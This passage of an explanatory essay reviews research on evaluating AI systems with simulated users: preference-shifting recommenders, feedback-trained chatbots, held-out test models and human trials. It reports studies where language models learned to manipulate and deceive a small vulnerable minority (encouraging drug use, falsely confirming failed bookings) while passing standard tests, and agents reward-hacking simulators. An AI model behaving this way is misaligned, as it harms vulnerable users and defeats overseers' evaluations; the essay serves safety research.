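| Engagement judged by | No penalty, true | No penalty, estimated | Penalty, true | Penalty, estimated |
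|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Starting preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Preferences after a random feed | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The penalty worked, but it reduced current engagement by about 14%. The learned model also ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its errors were larger for the unpenalised one, which an evaluator most needs to catch. It estimated the penalised system's total to within 3% of the true value, but its estimate for the unpenalised system was more than twice the true value. It also estimated that users with naturally developed tastes would mildly like a feed that they would have disliked.

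Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, because checking the estimates required knowing the users' true preferences, which only a simulation provides. They expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways than simulated ones, for example because people learn things about the world.

The baseline is also open to dispute. A random feed influences people too, and a penalty for departing from it would penalise a recommender for introducing someone to music she came to love. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to this baseline might be how a person's views would have changed over the same weeks with an ordinary search engine.

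*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that no baseline is enough to define harmless influence. In its example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first (−100), but seeing them changes his preferences, and from then on he enjoys them (+100). If the AI's score depends on his preferences at each moment, three rounds earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best policy is to convert him. Judging everything by his starting preferences prevents this. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies at the start, the same rule rewards the AI for keeping him that way. The paper compares eight such rules, and each either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. Summing three scores, as the earlier paper does, is a sensible hedge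 between rules, but it doesn't define harmless influence either.

### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also supplied the users' ratings. Training then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

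The conversations covered four situations. Users wanted a therapist's approval for a harmful habit, asked for an opinion on politics, asked whether to try something risky such as smoking, or tried to book a ticket when the booking tool had failed and they couldn't see the error. When every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, the chatbot began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

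Not every therapy user would realistically reward encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which most users rewarded sound advice. A small minority, described in the background text as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else properly. The result also held when the background text didn't call them gullible.

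A chatbot that tells the two groups of users apart can earn more reward than one that gives every user the same reply, because no single reply earns the most reward from both groups. Training reinforces that distinction for the same reason that it reinforces useful personalisation, so the behaviour didn't require a plan to deceive anyone.

An evaluation based on averages would probably miss the result. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and the chatbot moves them by 30 points on a 100-point scale and doesn't move anyone else. The average effect is 0.6 points. A random sample of 100 users contains no vulnerable users 13% of the time, and a stand-in fitted to the average person never represents one. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, and its scores were no different from those before training.

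Two attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved scores on standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. The booking assistant then stopped lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

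Williams and colleagues told the simulated users to reward bad replies, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such people are. They didn't use real users, partly because a live version could have harmed them. They reply that only a few such people need to exist, and the 2% result supports this. However, the background text made the vulnerable users fairly easy to recognise, whereas a deployed chatbot would have to identify them from what they say or from its memory of earlier conversations.

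### Which gains carry over to people

Other experiments tested the trained systems on real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audience members with 20 different personas chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the winning messages. For one of the models, simulated customers preferred the trained version's sales pitches to the original's 55.9% of the time. Real people preferred them in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%).

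The gain therefore carried over almost exactly, but the side effects were less consistent. The share of that model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Disinformation in its social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, while disinformation in the other model's posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people, and they didn't measure whether the false claims were what persuaded them.

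Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found that success depends on which simulated user an assistant is trained with. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. They then had 283 people complete writing tasks and compare two assistants' replies at each turn.

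In the table, the scores out of 100 come from language models judging simulated conversations. The second column uses a simulator fitted to a separate set of real chats that was not used in training.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the separate fitted user | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
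| Trained with a fitted user | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would have thought the two trained assistants equally good. People clearly disagreed, and found the first no better than the untrained assistant. Testing with the separate fitted user ranked the assistants correctly, but still showed a 12-point gain for the first that people didn't notice. The judges may partly explain this discrepancy, because training had already taught the assistants to please language-model judges. The simulated conversations also covered many more subjects than the writing tasks.

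Using a larger language model to role-play the user did not significantly improve results on a separate benchmark, but using a larger model fitted to data from real people did. The improvement seems to depend on having such data, but the data have to suit the situation. In Zhou and colleagues' study, models fine-tuned to act like users simulated customers poorly.

An AI can also exploit a simulated user even when the reward is accurate. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes customer-service agents that earn reward only if a database ends up in the correct state. The researchers trained one agent with a simulated customer whose wording hardly varied, and another with a more varied version. The first agent earned more reward during training. But when a different language model played the customer, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its performance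 with the customer it had trained on stayed steady. The researchers attribute this to the agent learning phrasings that drew extra hints from that particular simulator. The agent trained with the varied customer maintained its performance much better.

Making simulated users more varied isn't always enough. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users who leave out necessary details, but none of its training schedules served such users better than training with users who explain themselves well. Training on longer conversations doesn't solve the problem either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a chatbot trained over several turns with a simulated patient exploited its reward model in some of the same ways as one trained on single replies, such as asking several questions at once.

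*MIMESIS* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a simulator trained on human conversations and on 13 realistic habits. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user in tests with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users. This is good evidence that the agents hadn't merely adapted to one simulator. But the nine could share mistakes about people. Shared mistakes seem to explain a result in Suh and colleagues' experiment, where tests with a separate fitted user showed a gain in an assistant that people didn't notice.

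How well an AI's training must transfer from simulated users to people depends on the developer's aim. A company that wants more sales benefits if some of the tactics its AI learned in simulation also work on people, but a company that wants less manipulation can fail because of a single tactic its simulator doesn't capture.

### Picking the best of a thousand

To estimate how much protection selection might give a company, suppose it has 1,000 candidate systems, uses a user model to score how manipulative each one is, and picks the one with the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean.

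Suppose also that the scores and the candidates' real influence are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.8. Then

expected real influence = 0.8 × (−3.24) ≈ −2.6 standard deviations

The company expected the chosen system's influence to be 3.2 standard deviations below the mean and got 2.6, so the model overstated the benefit by about a quarter. The system is still far less manipulative than the average candidate. A larger search also helps: with a million candidates, the lowest score is about 4.9 standard deviations below the mean and the expected real influence is about 3.9 below.

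This is the favourable case because joint normality assumes that the model is as informative about extreme candidates as about ordinary ones. It also assumes that the model's errors are random noise, so there is no kind of candidate that the model systematically misjudges.

Suppose instead that five of the 1,000 candidates win people over by flattery, which the model can't represent and scores as harmless conversation. Their scores vary around a value 3 standard deviations below the mean score, but their real influence is 2 standard deviations above the mean influence. The correlation between score and real influence across all 1,000 candidates falls only from 0.80 to about 0.74, a drop an evaluator could easily attribute to chance. But about nine times in ten, the candidate with the lowest score is one of the five. Searching more candidates now makes the result worse, because with 10,000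 candidates and the same share of flatterers, the company will almost always pick a flatterer.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives conditions that limit how much a search can exploit a model's errors. The paper is about AI judges that score replies, but the mathematics also applies to user models. If a model's errors have no heavy tails, the amount by which it overrates the highest-scoring of K candidates grows at most in proportion to √(log K). Going from a thousand candidates to a million then raises the limit by only 41%. If the search reacts to earlier scores, the guarantee holds only if the errors still meet the same tail condition given everything the search has already seen.

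Training is a search of that kind, and it can easily break the condition. Each round makes the replies that scored well more common, so it moves the AI towards whatever the user model scores too highly. Researchers fitted the user model to conversations with earlier systems, and after enough rounds the new system may be having kinds of conversation that nobody has had before. The correlation of 0.8 applies to the candidates they started with and is little evidence of how accurate the user model is in these new conversations.

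### Small errors over fifty turns

Even a very accurate model of single replies can go badly wrong over a long conversation. Suppose a stand-in predicts how a person will respond at each turn, and the probability it gives to any set of possible responses is off by at most 0.01. Over 50 turns these errors can add up to

50 × 0.01 = 0.5

so the predicted probability of a given outcome could be wrong by as much as 0.5.

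Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that simple addition overstates the problem, because it can count the same error more than once. They track how far the real and predicted distributions overlap. At least 99% of the overlap survives each turn, so the largest possible error after 50 turns is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The following example reaches this limit. A woman talking to an investment chatbot has a 1% chance at each turn of deciding to move her pension into its risky fund, and once she decides, she doesn't change her mind. In the stand-in, that chance is zero. The stand-in is off by only one percentage point at each turn, but it predicts that nobody will have decided to move their pension by turn 50, when 39% of people like her will have.

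The possible loss doubles when a developer uses the model to find the best AI, because the model may overrate the chosen AI and underrate the one that would have been best. If outcomes score between 0 and 1, the chosen AI could fall short of the best one by up to 0.79.

These are worst cases, and in practice many errors will cancel out. More seriously, the bound requires an error of at most 0.01 in *every* situation the conversation can reach. An average error of 0.01 isn't enough, because the AI, like Dezfouli's adversary, partly chooses which situations the model has to predict. If a model is exactly right in 95% of ordinary situations and off by 0.2 in the rest, an AI that keeps the conversation in that 5% can put the forecast off by 0.89 after ten turns.

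### Several models, counting the worst verdict

One remedy is to score each system with several user models and count only the most worrying result. A system can then get a misleadingly good score only if all the models are wrong about it.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this on the models that score chatbot replies. When the researchers chose among many replies using the lowest score any model in the ensemble gave each one, the damage from over-optimisation practically disappeared. In reinforcement learning, it became smaller. But these tests used a larger network in place of human judgement, so the errors were those of one network imitating another. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used preferences from real people and had less encouraging results. Ensembles made reward models harder to exploit, but several real exploits survived because their models shared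 the same errors.

Afrin and Shihab work out how much shared errors matter when a developer averages the models. For J models whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ,

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)/J × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is only 23% smaller with five models than with one, and 29% smaller with infinitely many. As with raters, agreement between models doesn't rule out a shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such an error from the scores without an outside measurement or further assumptions.

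Taking the worst result from several models doesn't avoid this problem. The naive Bayesian user, the learner in the number puzzle and the rational program in MindGames are quite different models, but none of them responds to praise. A developer who used all three and took the worst result would still rate a flattering chatbot as no more influential than a blunt one.

Explicit models have an advantage here because a developer can see what each one leaves out. The developer could then build a set that models different people, such as one who enjoys praise, one who forgets earlier arguments and one who trusts confident speakers. Researchers still need to test whether such a set is harder to exploit than several networks trained on similar data. The set would also be stricter, since a single badly built model could rule out every useful system.

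### A penalty for unfamiliar conversations

A developer can also discourage the AI from entering situations that the user model wasn't trained on. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) proposes this for reward models, by penalising replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. It argues that ensembles can't eliminate the problem without information about such replies.

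For a user model, the penalty would grow as a conversation became less like the recorded ones. This would help with the five flattering candidates if the records contained hardly any flattery, but not if flattery was common and the model had no way to represent its effect. Measuring familiarity one message at a time would also miss a conversation of ordinary messages whose effect builds over 50 turns.

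The penalty in the recommender study is for unusual changes in the person, rather than unfamiliar replies. It could catch a familiar tactic that has an unusual effect, but only if the user model predicts that effect. Carroll and colleagues have shown that their penalty works on simulated people, and the penalty for unfamiliar replies comes from work on reward models, so neither has yet been tested as a safeguard against a chatbot's influence on real users.

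Both penalties also restrict improvement, because a chatbot that explains evidence unusually well will have unfamiliar conversations too. It may be better to send the least familiar conversations to human participants before deciding whether to discourage them.

### A model kept out of training

The developer can also keep one user model out of training and use it only to test the finished system. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, an Alignment Forum post, illustrates the benefit with a scenario in which only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce a safe AI and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems, 90 of the 100 safe ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 unsafe ones, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being safe, up from 10%. If the developer trains systems to pass the test, unsafe ones will learn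 to pass too, and a pass may be almost no evidence of safety. The post also considers the objection that real conditions will be worse. If only 1% of systems are safe and safe ones are just twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of safety to only about 2%.

This remedy has the best evidence from experiments with simulated users. In the customer-service study, a second simulator revealed a decline that didn't show up with the first. In Suh and colleagues' study, a separate simulator ranked the assistants in the same order as people did. The experiment with vulnerable users shows how the remedy can fail, because the standard tests also played no part in training and still missed the manipulation. The test model therefore has to include the kinds of people the AI might single out.

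The spare model also becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, because a developer who keeps adjusting an AI until it passes is gradually training it on the test. Using the spare model to choose among 1,000 candidates would repeat the selection problem with a different set of errors. Using it on five finalists is much safer. The lowest of five independent scores is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the selection is less likely to favor a candidate because of the model's mistakes.

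### Regular trials with people

Unlike the other remedies, trials with people measure the AI's effect independently of the user model. El and Zou, and Suh and colleagues, each ran a trial after training had finished. Small trials at several points during training would be more informative. If the score the user model gave the AI kept improving while the measured effect on people stopped improving or got worse, the developer would know roughly when the AI had begun to exploit the user model, and could go back to an earlier version of the AI.

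The trials have to measure influence directly, because an assistant that people like, or one that completes its tasks, may still be changing users' beliefs in ways they wouldn't want. Zhou and colleagues found that the automatic pass mark in their customer-service tests was largely unrelated to how people rated the conversations.

Ordinary trials are poor at detecting harm to a small group. One example is the chatbot that moves 2% of users by 30 points and everyone else by nothing. If individual changes otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial would need about 4,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the average difference. A trial that recruited only people from the vulnerable group would need only a few. Developers can use a user model to help choose which kinds of people to recruit, even when its forecasts are unreliable. Because these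 people are the most at risk, the trial should use harmless topics, as the DeepMind studies did.

Developers can also use the results to improve the simulator. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) proposes training the simulator as well as the AI, so that the simulator's behaviour stays close to that of real users. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to remain realistic as the assistant changes, and suggest retraining it repeatedly. Dezfouli and colleagues recommend much the same cycle for their models of human choice. However, data used for retraining can no longer provide an independent test, so the developer needs to set aside some participants whose responses are never used to train the simulator.
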